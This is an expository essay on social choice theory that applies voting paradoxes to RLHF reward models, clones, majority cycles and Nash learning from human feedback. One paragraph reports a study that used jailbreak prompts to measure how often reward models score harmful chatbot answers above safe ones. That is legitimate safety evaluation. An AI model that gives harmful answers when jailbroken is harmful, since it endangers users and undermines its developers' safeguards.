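Felsenthal checked 17 voting procedures for his 14 paradoxes. Plurality and the Borda count were vulnerable to the fewest, six each, and instant runoff was vulnerable to nine. He warns that these totals may be meaningless, because some paradoxes are special cases of others and some are much worse.

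He instead disqualifies any rule that allows what he calls a "cardinal sin", however rarely. A rule must not elect a candidate whom a majority ranks last, or one whom every voter ranks below the same rival. It must also be monotonic and elect anyone who has a majority of first choices. These requirements exclude plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count. He then requires Condorcet consistency, and rejects minimax because it can elect a Condorcet loser.

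That leaves Felsenthal with Kemeny's rule and Copeland's, which gives a candidate one point for each rival they beat and half a point for each tie. Copeland's rule is easier to explain, but in a cycle of three it gives everyone one point, so there is no single winner. Kemeny's rule chooses the order B, C, A in the cycle with margins of 10, 20 and 30. Felsenthal prefers it for elections with few candidates. With ten candidates, there are 3,628,800 orders to consider.

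His list has no test for clones, and adding one would change the verdict. Suppose two clones of A are added to that cycle. The order that puts B first now goes against three 10-vote majorities, or 30 votes in total. Putting C first, then A and its clones, then B goes against only B's 20-vote majority over C, so Kemeny's rule elects C instead of B. Copeland's rule also fails the test, because a candidate gets an extra point for each clone of a candidate it beats. Ranked pairs and Split Cycle, which are not among his 17 procedures, avoid all of his cardinal sins and also pass the clone test.

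A group of voters can sometimes gain by lying under a Condorcet-consistent rule even when there is a Condorcet winner, though Felsenthal also argues that voters who know one another's preferences can't. Suppose 49 voters rank the candidates LMR, 40 rank them RML and 11 rank them MLR. M is the Condorcet winner, beating L by 51 to 49 and R by 60 to 40. If 12 of L's supporters falsely rank R above M, R beats M by 52 to 48, which creates a cycle. M's win over L is the narrowest in the cycle, so Kemeny's rule elects L.

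The choice of rule depends on which paradoxes one considers most serious. Fox and Bruyns class monotonicity failures and no-show paradoxes as antidemocratic and look for a good version of the Borda count, though Borda can fail to elect a majority's first choice. Someone who weighted each paradox by its likelihood might reinstate minimax, which can elect a Condorcet loser only when there is a cycle among the candidates who beat that loser. Holliday and Pacuit reply that nobody knows the true probabilities and that unlikely failures do happen, as in Burlington. That is a good reason to prefer a guarantee against a paradox when it requires no sacrifice, but here each guarantee requires giving up another.

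### Scores instead of rankings

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so one way around it is to ask voters for scores instead. In range voting, each voter scores every candidate, and the candidate with the highest average wins. If one candidate withdraws and nobody changes their other scores, the remaining candidates keep the same averages and therefore the same order.

But voters have good reason to change their scores when the field of candidates changes. Someone who gives A 10 points, B 8 and C 0 is using most of the scale to keep C from winning. If C withdraws, that voter can help A beat B by cutting B's score to 0. C can therefore still be a spoiler, even though C's presence would not affect whether A or B scored higher if voters kept their scores the same.

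Score voting also doesn't guarantee majority rule, even with two candidates. Suppose 60 voters give A 10 points and B 8, while 40 give B 10 and A 0. B wins by 880 points to 600, although 60 percent of the voters prefer A. A defender can say that B should win because the minority cares more, but that assumes one person's 8 means the same as another's, which nobody can check. The majority could also have elected A by giving B a 0.

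Approval voting has the same difficulty in a simpler form. If the voters in the 55-voter example each mark one candidate, A wins. If they mark two, D wins with 27 marks to B's 26, and if they mark three, E wins with all 55. The rankings are the same in each case, so the winner depends on where voters draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates.

### Leaving the choice to chance

A voting rule can also choose at random when the majorities cycle, using a lottery that gives each candidate a probability of winning. One lottery beats another if a candidate drawn from the first has, on average, a positive margin over a candidate drawn from the second. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) defines it as the solution of a two-player game in which the payoffs are the margins. If p(x) and q(y) are the probabilities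 that two lotteries give to candidates x and y, and m(x, y) is the margin of x over y, then p is maximal if the sum of p(x)q(y)m(x, y) over all x and y is at least zero for every q.

In the cycle where A beats B by 10, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 30, the probabilities are 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. We can check this by comparing each candidate with the lottery.

| Opponent | Lottery's average margin |
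|---|---|
| A | 1/2 × (−10) + 1/6 × 30 = 0 |
| B | 1/3 × 10 + 1/6 × (−20) = 0 |
| C | 1/3 × (−30) + 1/2 × 20 = 0 |

No single candidate beats the lottery on average, so no mixture of candidates does either. In a cycle of three, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins with certainty.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* proves that no deterministic voting rule satisfies both reinforcement and independence of clones. Maximal lotteries, which use chance, satisfy both and also elect Condorcet winners. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) presents maximal lotteries as a possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, since several theorists regard reinforcement as the defining property of Borda's rule.

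The conflict is resolved in Condorcet's favor. In the 55-voter example, the maximal lottery elects E with certainty. It avoids the two-district problem partly because reinforcement is a weaker requirement for lotteries, applying only when both districts choose the same lottery. The East elects A with certainty and the West gives each candidate a one-third chance, so the combined electorate can elect B without violating reinforcement.

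Lotteries don't escape every paradox. If five voters who rank A just above C swap the two, C's margin over A rises from 30 to 40, but C's chance of winning falls from 1/6 to 1/7. Brandt and colleagues also show that, with 12 or more voters, no Condorcet-consistent lottery can guarantee that voting never lowers a voter's chance of getting a given candidate or someone they like better.

The most obvious drawback is that a second draw from the same ballots could produce a different winner. A has a one-third chance of winning even though C beats A by 30 votes. Supporters of a candidate who lost the draw might find the result hard to accept. But officials would seldom need to draw, because cycles are rare in large elections. In the Minneapolis cycle, the lottery would have given Worlobah a 71 percent chance, Arab 23 percent and Gordon 6 percent.

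## Which voting rule is hidden in training AI on human preferences?

Companies that build chatbots ask people to compare answers, and people often disagree. Training combines their conflicting judgments into one score for each answer, much as an election combines votes. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that the usual training methods apply particular voting rules, most notably the Borda count, even when their designers mean to take no position on how to combine preferences.

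### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already answer questions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one.
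2. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

The second step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the chance that an annotator prefers x to y is

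P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

This probability is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

The model treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If 60 percent of annotators prefer x, the formula gives x the same small lead whether everyone is slightly unsure or two groups disagree completely.

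### Why the scores follow Borda

Suppose annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Raising an answer's score makes the comparisons it won more probable under the model and those it lost less probable. At the best fit, these effects balance, so the answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual win rate.

This determines the order of the scores. If x has a higher score than y, the formula gives x a better chance than y against every third answer, and a better than even chance against y. So x's predicted average win rate is higher than y's. The predicted averages match the actual ones, so x's actual average win rate is also higher. An answer's average win rate is its Borda count divided by a constant, so the scores rank the answers by Borda count.

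We can fit the scores for the 55-voter example by treating the candidates as answers and the voters as annotators who compare every pair. Only the differences between scores matter, so we set A's score to zero.

| Answer | Borda count | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 32.7% | 0 |
| B | 101 | 45.9% | 0.45 |
| C | 107 | 48.6% | 0.54 |
| D | 136 | 61.8% | 0.98 |
| E | 134 | 60.9% | 0.95 |

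D comes first, although majorities prefer E to every alternative. The fitted scores imply that 50.8 percent of annotators prefer D to E, when only 49.1 percent do. One score per answer can't reproduce all ten head-to-head results, and the best overall fit reverses the result between D and E.

The last step of training can turn D's tiny lead into a large one. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × score), where β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Suppose the language model originally gave each of the five answers 20 percent of the time. With β at 1, it would give D 28 percent of the time and E 27 percent. With β at 10, it would give D 57 percent of the time and E 42 percent, and with β at 100, it would give D about 96 percent of the time.

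Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In 2009, Lowell Bruce Anderson and others stated the link to the Borda count in nearly its present form. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved it for RLHF with annotators who differ in ways that the reward model's input does not capture.

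*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF, like the Borda count, can reject an answer that most annotators like best.

Some developers might be happy with the Borda count because it favors answers acceptable to many people over those that please a narrow majority and annoy everyone else. That may be a good policy for a chatbot with millions of users. Halpern and colleagues also report the usual criticism that the rule gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

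### Which answers people compare

Voters in an election know the list of candidates, but in RLHF the list is a small sample of everything the language model might have written. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that differences between the two settings affect how we should interpret voting theorems when we apply them to training. The choice of comparisons is one of the most important differences.

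Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that annotators see every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues assume only that the two answers in a comparison are independent draws from the same source. If that source produces some answers more often than others, the scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which beating a common answer counts for more than beating a rare one. Which answer wins then depends partly on how often the language model produces each one.

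Without that assumption, the scores need not follow any Borda count. In the 55-voter example, D leads because it beats C by 43 to 12, while E beats C by only 36 to 19. Suppose everyone's preferences stay the same, but annotators compare C with D only half as often as other pairs. E's score is then about 0.06 higher than D's, and E comes first. If they never compare C with D, D falls to third place, behind both C and E.

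*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this sensitivity to the choice of comparisons as a key limitation of RLHF. The choice matters when no set of scores fits every pair, as in the 55-voter example. If the Bradley-Terry formula described the annotators perfectly, any sufficiently large set of comparisons that connected all the answers would lead to the same scores.

This weakens the case for Borda in RLHF. In an election, a defender of the Borda count can argue that voters' opinions of C are evidence of how strongly they feel about D and E. That argument is harder to make when C is in the comparison only because a program happened to generate it.

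### What the reward model doesn't know about annotators

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income or the instructions the annotator received.

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal grants for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms the few who need them.

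Suppose 80 percent of users each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, and the other 20 percent each gain 10. Mentioning them gives an average benefit of 1.2 units per user, but it loses the comparison by 80 to 20. With only two options, every majority rule gives the same result, so the problem is not specific to Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always find the answers with the highest average benefit. Developers would need other evidence of how much each person cares, and they might not want to follow it, since that could give too much influence to people with extreme preferences.

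The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the 55-voter example, 12 annotators rank the answers BEDCA, so they prefer E to D. If three of them falsely said they preferred C to D, D's total would fall from 136 to 133, and E would win with 134. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a different deterministic rule would only change who can gain by lying. The danger is probably small with paid annotators, who rarely know what others have answered or care which answer wins. It is greater if a company trains on feedback from the public, because an organized group could take part.

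Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of answers published by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

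| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, they trained a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. An answer that was very helpful but also harmful had a wide range, so it scored badly.

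The experiment shows that combining two standards without recording which one applied can hide a serious conflict. It is weaker evidence about the Borda count, because almost any way of averaging the two halves would give a result between 3.7 and 52.4 percent. The paper's smaller test with artificial data is more direct. It used a case built so that the Borda count and the average benefit ranked the options very differently, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

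### Overruling a unanimous preference

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues checked reward models against two standards from voting theory. Unanimity, one of Arrow's conditions, here requires that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that when the head-to-head majorities form a consistent order, the scores follow it.

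A reward model that can give every answer any score passes the first test, because the Borda count does, but it fails the second. In the 55-voter example, the majorities rank the answers E, D, C, B, A, while the model's scores rank them D, E, C, B, A.

Real reward models compute scores from features of the answers, so that they can also score answers that nobody has compared. This means the scores cannot be set separately. Ge and colleagues proved that this constraint can make reward models fail even unanimity, under the Bradley-Terry model and broad generalizations of it.

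Their counterexample, as retold in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), has two groups of annotators and two features, which we can call length and accuracy. Two thirds of the annotators value both features equally, and one third just want shorter answers.

| Answer | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks the answers abc, and the smaller group ranks them cba. The best fit makes the gap between a and b equal to the gap between b and c. If a score must be a weighted sum of the two features, it can produce equal gaps only by rewarding length and ignoring accuracy.

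Adding a nearly identical copy of each answer barely changes the fit. Suppose the copy of c is very slightly shorter than c, and its gain in accuracy is twice its loss in length. Both groups prefer the copy, but the reward model scores it lower because it is shorter. Ranking this pair correctly would hardly improve the fit because the two answers are so close together. The comparisons between a, b and c affect the fit much more.

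Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, and for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upward, if the size of its parameters is suitably limited. But their polynomial counterexamples need more answers as the degree rises, from eight at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy don't show that a large network would fail on a particular set of comparisons.

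The misranked answers in these proofs also have nearly identical features, so the failure would often be harmless. But two medical answers that differ in a single digit might have very similar features even if everyone agrees that one of them is dangerous.

With many annotators, unanimous preferences are rare. Hollender and Kraiczy are more interested in training in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer can easily be better than another on every principle, and a reward model that scores the better answer lower is clearly wrong.

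When scores are weighted sums of the features, changing the data can restore unanimity. Under suitable assumptions, unanimity holds if the differences between the compared answers are all the same size and point in all directions equally often, so that no feature dominates the fit. Real answers vary much more in some ways than in others, so developers could only approximate this condition by selecting or reweighting comparisons. Even when the condition is met, the scores can contradict a consistent majority order.

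Adding more features can also make a reward model less accurate. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from disagreements that no single score can reproduce, including majority cycles, and it tends to grow as the features capture more differences. In tests that included ratings of jokes and sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, a medium level of detail often gave the smallest total error.

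### Paraphrases as clones

A language model often gives the same answer several times in slightly different words. The Borda count is vulnerable to clones, so these paraphrases can change the result.

Suppose the language model in the 55-voter example also writes B′, a paraphrase of B. Annotators split evenly between B and B′ and treat the two identically in every other comparison. D beats B′ by 29 to 26, which raises D's total from 136 to 165. E beats B′ by 33 to 22, which raises E's total from 134 to 167. Adding a paraphrase of the fourth-place answer has moved E ahead of D into first place. A paraphrase of C instead would have increased D's lead over E from 2 points to 9.

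In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a reward-fitting method robust to clones if adding an answer almost identical to an existing one gives the two almost the same score and hardly changes any other score. They prove that standard reward fitting fails this test.

Their remedy gives less weight to answers that have close neighbors. They represent every possible answer as a point in a space, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the sample. The weight of each comparison is the product of its two answers' weights. In the example, suppose each of the five original answers has a weight of one fifth. When B′ is added, B and B′ get one tenth each, the other weights stay the same, and the fitted scores return to those in the first table.

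So the method removes the effect of the paraphrase but still ranks D above E. It stops the number of copies from deciding the result, but it does not resolve the dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

The guarantee also depends on how developers measure the distance between answers. It assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as answers move apart, so people should be almost evenly split between two very close answers. If most people clearly prefer one of two "copies", perhaps because it is better organized, the measure leaves out something they care about. Developers still have to decide what counts as similar, even though they no longer have to find and delete duplicates.

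### Training with a different rule

If several people judge each pair of answers, developers can change the voting rule without changing the rest of the process by replacing the votes with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the scores. A result of 28 to 27 then counts the same as 55 to 0. An answer's average win rate now depends only on how many other answers it beats, so the scores follow Copeland's rule. In the 55-voter example, E wins four contests, D three, C two, B one and A none, and the scores rank them in that order.

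(With labels this consistent, larger gaps between the scores always improve the fit, so the scores would grow forever. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order here.)

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI systems use majority labels because their developers regard minority votes as noise. For these systems, the hidden rule is closer to Copeland's than to Borda's. It elects Condorcet winners but ignores the size of each majority, and clones can change the result when no answer beats all the others.

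It also needs enough annotators to find the majority, which is much harder when the majority is small. If developers asked 11 randomly chosen members of the 55-voter group to compare D with E, the chance that most would pick E would be only about 53 percent.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) studies another family of rules, which move closer to majority rule as a parameter grows. These rules can violate pairwise majority consistency at every finite setting and always satisfy it only in the infinite limit. An and Du warn more generally that when developers train a system to optimize for a voting principle, the finished system may still violate it without anyone noticing.

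### Does one label per comparison respect majorities?

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well if it violates so many principles of voting. They answer that companies usually have only one person label each comparison, a practice they think the criticism of RLHF overlooks.

Xiao and colleagues assume that every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label. Each answer's win rate against another is then either 0 or 100 percent, as it would be with majority labels, and the scores follow Copeland's rule. An answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, and if the labels form a consistent order, the scores follow it. They conclude that under these conditions RLHF satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

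The proof is sound, but its "majority" is a majority of the labels in the dataset, not of the people whose preferences they are supposed to represent. With one label per pair, that majority is one person. If a different randomly chosen member of the 55-voter group labels each of the ten pairs, E, the real Condorcet winner, wins all four of its comparisons 13.5 percent of the time, and D wins all four of its own 13.6 percent of the time. The reward model's guarantee therefore applies to D slightly more often than to E. About 64 percent of the time, no answer wins all four.

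An answer's expected number of wins is its Borda count divided by 55, so D wins slightly more comparisons than E on average. A reward model learns from many prompts, and where it treats similar prompts and answers alike, it in effect combines single labels from many different people. The win rates are then no longer 0 or 100 percent, and the scores move back toward Borda's order.

It is less realistic to assume that every pair of answers has a label than to assume that no pair has more than one. Halpern and colleagues describe the data as sparse, covering only a few of the possible comparisons. If a prompt has only two answers and one person compares them, the "Condorcet winner" is whichever answer that person picked.

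Developers sometimes get a label for every pair by asking one annotator to rank several answers and then splitting the ranking into comparisons. This meets the assumption exactly, but all the labels for that prompt come from the same person, whose favorite gets the highest score. If the annotator were drawn at random from the 55-voter example, A would come first 33 percent of the time, although 37 of the 55 voters rank it last, and E would come first 11 percent of the time.

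In the proof, the reward model can also give each answer any score, which real reward models can't do. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a result of the cost of hiring more annotators. They recommend majority labels for developers who collect several judgments of each pair.

RLHF's success has a simpler explanation. Halpern and colleagues observe that it has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree, and when people agree, nearly every voting rule picks the same answer. On questions that divide people, collecting one label per comparison saves money but gives developers no direct way to tell which answer most people prefer.

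## Do majority cycles matter for choosing AI behavior?

Sometimes no answer beats every alternative in a majority vote, however many labels developers collect. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the city center should be closed to cars. The chatbot could take a side (A), set out the arguments on both sides (B) or decline to discuss politics (C). A hundred annotators rank these answers.

| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
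|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

The 25 in the bottom row want the chatbot to stay out of politics, but if it does reply, they prefer a frank answer. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40, so the majorities form a cycle.

### Why no score fits

A reward model gives each answer a single numerical score. To match these majorities, it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

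Dong and colleagues' short proof for three equal groups also works here. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each win rate requires a particular gap between two scores. A's 65 percent against B requires a lead of 0.62, B's 75 percent against C a lead of 1.10, and C's 60 percent against A a lead of 0.41. The gaps from A to B to C and back to A must add up to zero, because they start and end at the same score. These add up to 2.12, so no set of scores can produce all three win rates, even with more data or a larger reward model.

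The best-fitting scores are 0.34 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Share the scores imply |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

Any set of scores must contradict at least one of the majorities, and these scores contradict two. If developers strongly optimize the chatbot for these scores, it will nearly always give answer B, even though 65 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B.

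Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair is tied and there is no cycle, some set of scores agrees with every majority. This means only that the majority's choice in each pair gets the higher score, by any amount. Standard training may still not find such scores. In the 55-voter example, the scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for E, D, C, B and A would agree with every majority, but the usual fit puts D above E.

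Majority votes can still settle the choice when there is a cycle. In another of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 percent of the vote. The fourth answer is therefore the Condorcet winner, even though no reward model can represent all of those majorities.

### Inconsistent people and AI judges

Each of the 100 annotators above is consistent, but a single person's choices can also form a cycle. Someone might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its tone. A careless person who guesses on all three pairs has a one in four chance of producing a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. An AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a human annotator, can be inconsistent in the same ways.

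A cycle caused by careless labeling is an error, and a reward model improves the data by removing it. But majority cycles can also arise when each person's preferences are consistent, and more careful labeling will not remove those because they are not errors. Liu and colleagues argue that human irrationality makes the case against reward models even stronger, but this is true only if developers want the chatbot to reproduce that irrationality.

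The two cases can produce the same pairwise totals, as Saari pointed out about elections, and ordinary training data contains little besides these totals. To tell the cases apart, developers would have to ask the same people to compare all three pairs.

### Which number has to grow?

Liu and colleagues also proved that cycles become almost certain under some assumptions about how annotators rank answers. With n answers and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

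1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. So the number that must grow is the number of answers, and three annotators are enough. Dong and colleagues report the theorem as a result about a growing pool of annotators, which is a mistake. If all rankings are equally likely and there are three answers, adding annotators never raises the probability of a cycle above the classical limit of 8.8 percent.

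If three annotators rank answers at random, with every ranking equally likely, a majority cycle becomes more likely as the number of answers grows. Any three answers have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. A longer list can be divided into trios that share no answers, and the rankings within each trio are independent of those within the others. With 30 answers there are ten such trios, and the probability of at least one cycle is at least 44 percent. With 300 answers it is at least 99.7 percent. The true probabilities are higher because cycles can also form among answers from different trios.

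That cycle could be anywhere in the list, even among the three worst answers. Whether there is a Condorcet winner matters more for choosing an answer. Liu and colleagues proved that the probability of having one also falls toward zero as the number of answers, n, grows, but much more slowly. With three annotators it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

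### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires each annotator to rank all n answers without ties, independently of the other annotators. Either every ranking is equally likely, or the rankings follow what the paper calls the Luce model. In that model, each answer has a weight, and an annotator picks a first choice at random with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many answers there are, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

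Other assumptions give the opposite result. If annotators disagree only about how long an answer should be, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, Black's theorem rules out cycles for any odd number of annotators and any number of answers. One version of Liu and colleagues' result on Condorcet winners allows some annotators to have any preferences, but more than half must still follow the Luce model.

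The Luce model also weakens their conclusion, because it implies that the population's majorities cannot form a cycle. Under the model, the share of the whole population that prefers answer x to answer y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a reward model could represent the majorities perfectly.

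The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel can misrepresent the population. If x has twice the weight of y, two thirds of the population prefer x, but a random panel of three will favor y 26 percent of the time, while a panel of 101 almost never will. For a fixed list of answers with different weights, hiring more annotators makes cycles rarer, which is the opposite of what Dong and colleagues' summary suggests. Cycles persist in large panels when all rankings are equally likely, but then the population is evenly split on every pair.

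Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, reward models will fail to represent human preferences, but they prove only that a small panel judging a very long list of answers will probably produce a cycle somewhere. That cycle may not matter much. A language model can write an unlimited number of answers, but many are paraphrases of one another, and if a cycle involves only three paraphrases, it makes no important difference which one is chosen.

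### Do real annotators produce cycles?

Measured rates of majority cycles in people's preferences over AI answers are hard to find. Liu and colleagues tested their formula for Condorcet winners on simulated rankings, and they cite a 2001 work from outside AI as evidence that real preferences can cycle. Measuring these rates would require several people to judge each pair among at least three answers to the same prompt, and ordinary training data doesn't include such judgments.

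*Beyond Arrow* (2026) comes closest to measuring majority cycles in this setting, but its candidates are AI models and its voters are measures of performance. It uses published results for language models on exam questions in 57 subjects, with six measures that include accuracy, running time and length of output. For each set of three measures, one model beats another if it does better on more of the measures than the other does. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models.

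That figure is high partly because the search was broad. Six measures form 20 sets of three, and a subject counted if any set produced a cycle among any models. The figure is weak evidence about human annotators. It is more relevant to developers who combine a few written principles instead of people's opinions, because principles such as brevity and thoroughness can conflict in the same way as these measures.

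Elections and polls give a rough idea of how often annotators' preferences will form a cycle. Cycles are very rare in city elections with thousands of voters. But a panel of five annotators is more like the online polls that Todd and Volić examined, and about a quarter of those had no Condorcet winner.

### Learning to win comparisons

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method in 2023 that does without scores. It is called Nash learning from human feedback, after the game theorist John Nash, and works as follows:

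1. Developers train a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who would prefer one to the other. No answer has a score of its own, so the preference model can record that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
2. Two language models answer the same prompts, and each learns to write answers that beat the other's as often as possible.
3. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither could do better by answering differently.

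If π and π′ are the two models' probabilities of giving each answer, the method looks for

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

The game is symmetric, so each side wins half the time at the equilibrium, and no other way of answering would win more than half the time against either side. This property defines a maximal lottery, the voting rule that picks a winner at random when the majorities cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the equilibrium and the maximal lottery are the same. The proof allows for people who are indifferent between two answers, provided they choose at random. People may tend to pick whichever answer comes first, so developers should vary the order in which they show the answers.

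Nash learning selects Condorcet winners, so in the 55-voter example it would always give answer E. In the example about cars, it would take a side 50 percent of the time, present both sides 20 percent and decline 30 percent.

*Jackpot!* also tests this on Gemma 2, a small Google language model with 2 billion parameters. The prompt asks for a favorite color, and each test uses 2,048 simulated comparisons instead of human judgments. One copy of the model was trained with RLHF and another with a method in the same family as Nash learning.

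| Simulated people | RLHF | Nash-type method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 prefer red, then green, then blue; 3 prefer blue, then red, then green | Red | Blue |
| The same people, without green | Blue | Blue |
| 3 people in a cycle | One arbitrary color every time | Each color about a third of the time |

Blue is the first choice of three of the five people, but RLHF chooses it only when green is absent. The experiment confirms that the mathematics holds in a real training process. It used only one prompt and three one-word answers, so it doesn't show how well the method handles real disagreements over long answers.

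### What the lottery costs

Random answers are less strange from a chatbot than from an election. Language models already choose their words partly at random, and a chatbot answers the same question many times, so across many users it gives each answer in proportion to its probability. But if one person asks about cars twice, the chatbot may take a side the first time and refuse to discuss politics the second. Such inconsistency would be unacceptable for a question about the dose of a medicine.

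Liu and colleagues count the randomness as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences, whereas a model trained hard enough with RLHF settles on a single answer. But Nash learning mixes its answers only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51 percent of people prefer x to y, it always gives x, even though 49 percent prefer y. Even in a cycle, the probabilities do not match the size of the groups. In the example about cars, 35 percent of annotators like B best, but the chatbot gives it only 20 percent of the time. Some answers in a cycle may never appear. Liu and colleagues give a cycle of four answers in which the equilibrium uses three of them a third of the time each and the fourth not at all.

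Nash learning is also very sensitive to close results. In the 55-voter example, if one voter who ranks E just above D swapped them, the method would switch from always giving E to always giving D. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original language model, as in RLHF. The penalty makes such switches less abrupt, but it also means the result is no longer exactly a maximal lottery.

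Training is probably harder as well. With ten answers, a reward model has to learn ten scores, while a preference model has to learn 45 win rates, most of them from few labels or none. If careless annotators create a cycle in those labels, the preference model may learn it, and the chatbot will then mix its answers for no good reason. The language model must also learn against an opponent that keeps changing. This extra effort gains nothing when a single Bradley-Terry model describes everyone's preferences, because RLHF and Nash learning then choose the same answer, as Liu and colleagues show.

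### Which method serves people better on average?

Another possible aim, besides following the majority, is to maximize the average benefit to users. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much of this benefit a method loses because it uses only comparisons between answers. They suppose that each user assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the best possible average value divided by the average the method achieves, for the population of users that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best possible average for every population.

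Users in this model sometimes pick the answer they value less. The probability that a user picks x over y is the logistic function of k(u(x) − u(y)), where u is the value the user places on an answer and k measures how reliably users choose the answer they value more. When k is 5, a user who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99 percent of the time. If the difference in value is 0.1, the user picks the answer they value more 62 percent of the time. The comparisons therefore contain some information about strength of preference, but not enough, as this population shows.

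| Users | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1 | 0 |
| 81% | 0 | 0.1 |

When k is 5, x wins 49.5 percent of the comparisons, so y is the majority's choice. But x has the higher average value, 0.19 compared with 0.081 for y, because most users barely care and a minority cares a great deal.

If we raise the first group to about 19.9 percent, comparisons between x and y split evenly. If we also add many more answers that each user values exactly as they value y, every comparison splits evenly, and no method can tell which answer is x from only one comparison per user.

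Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

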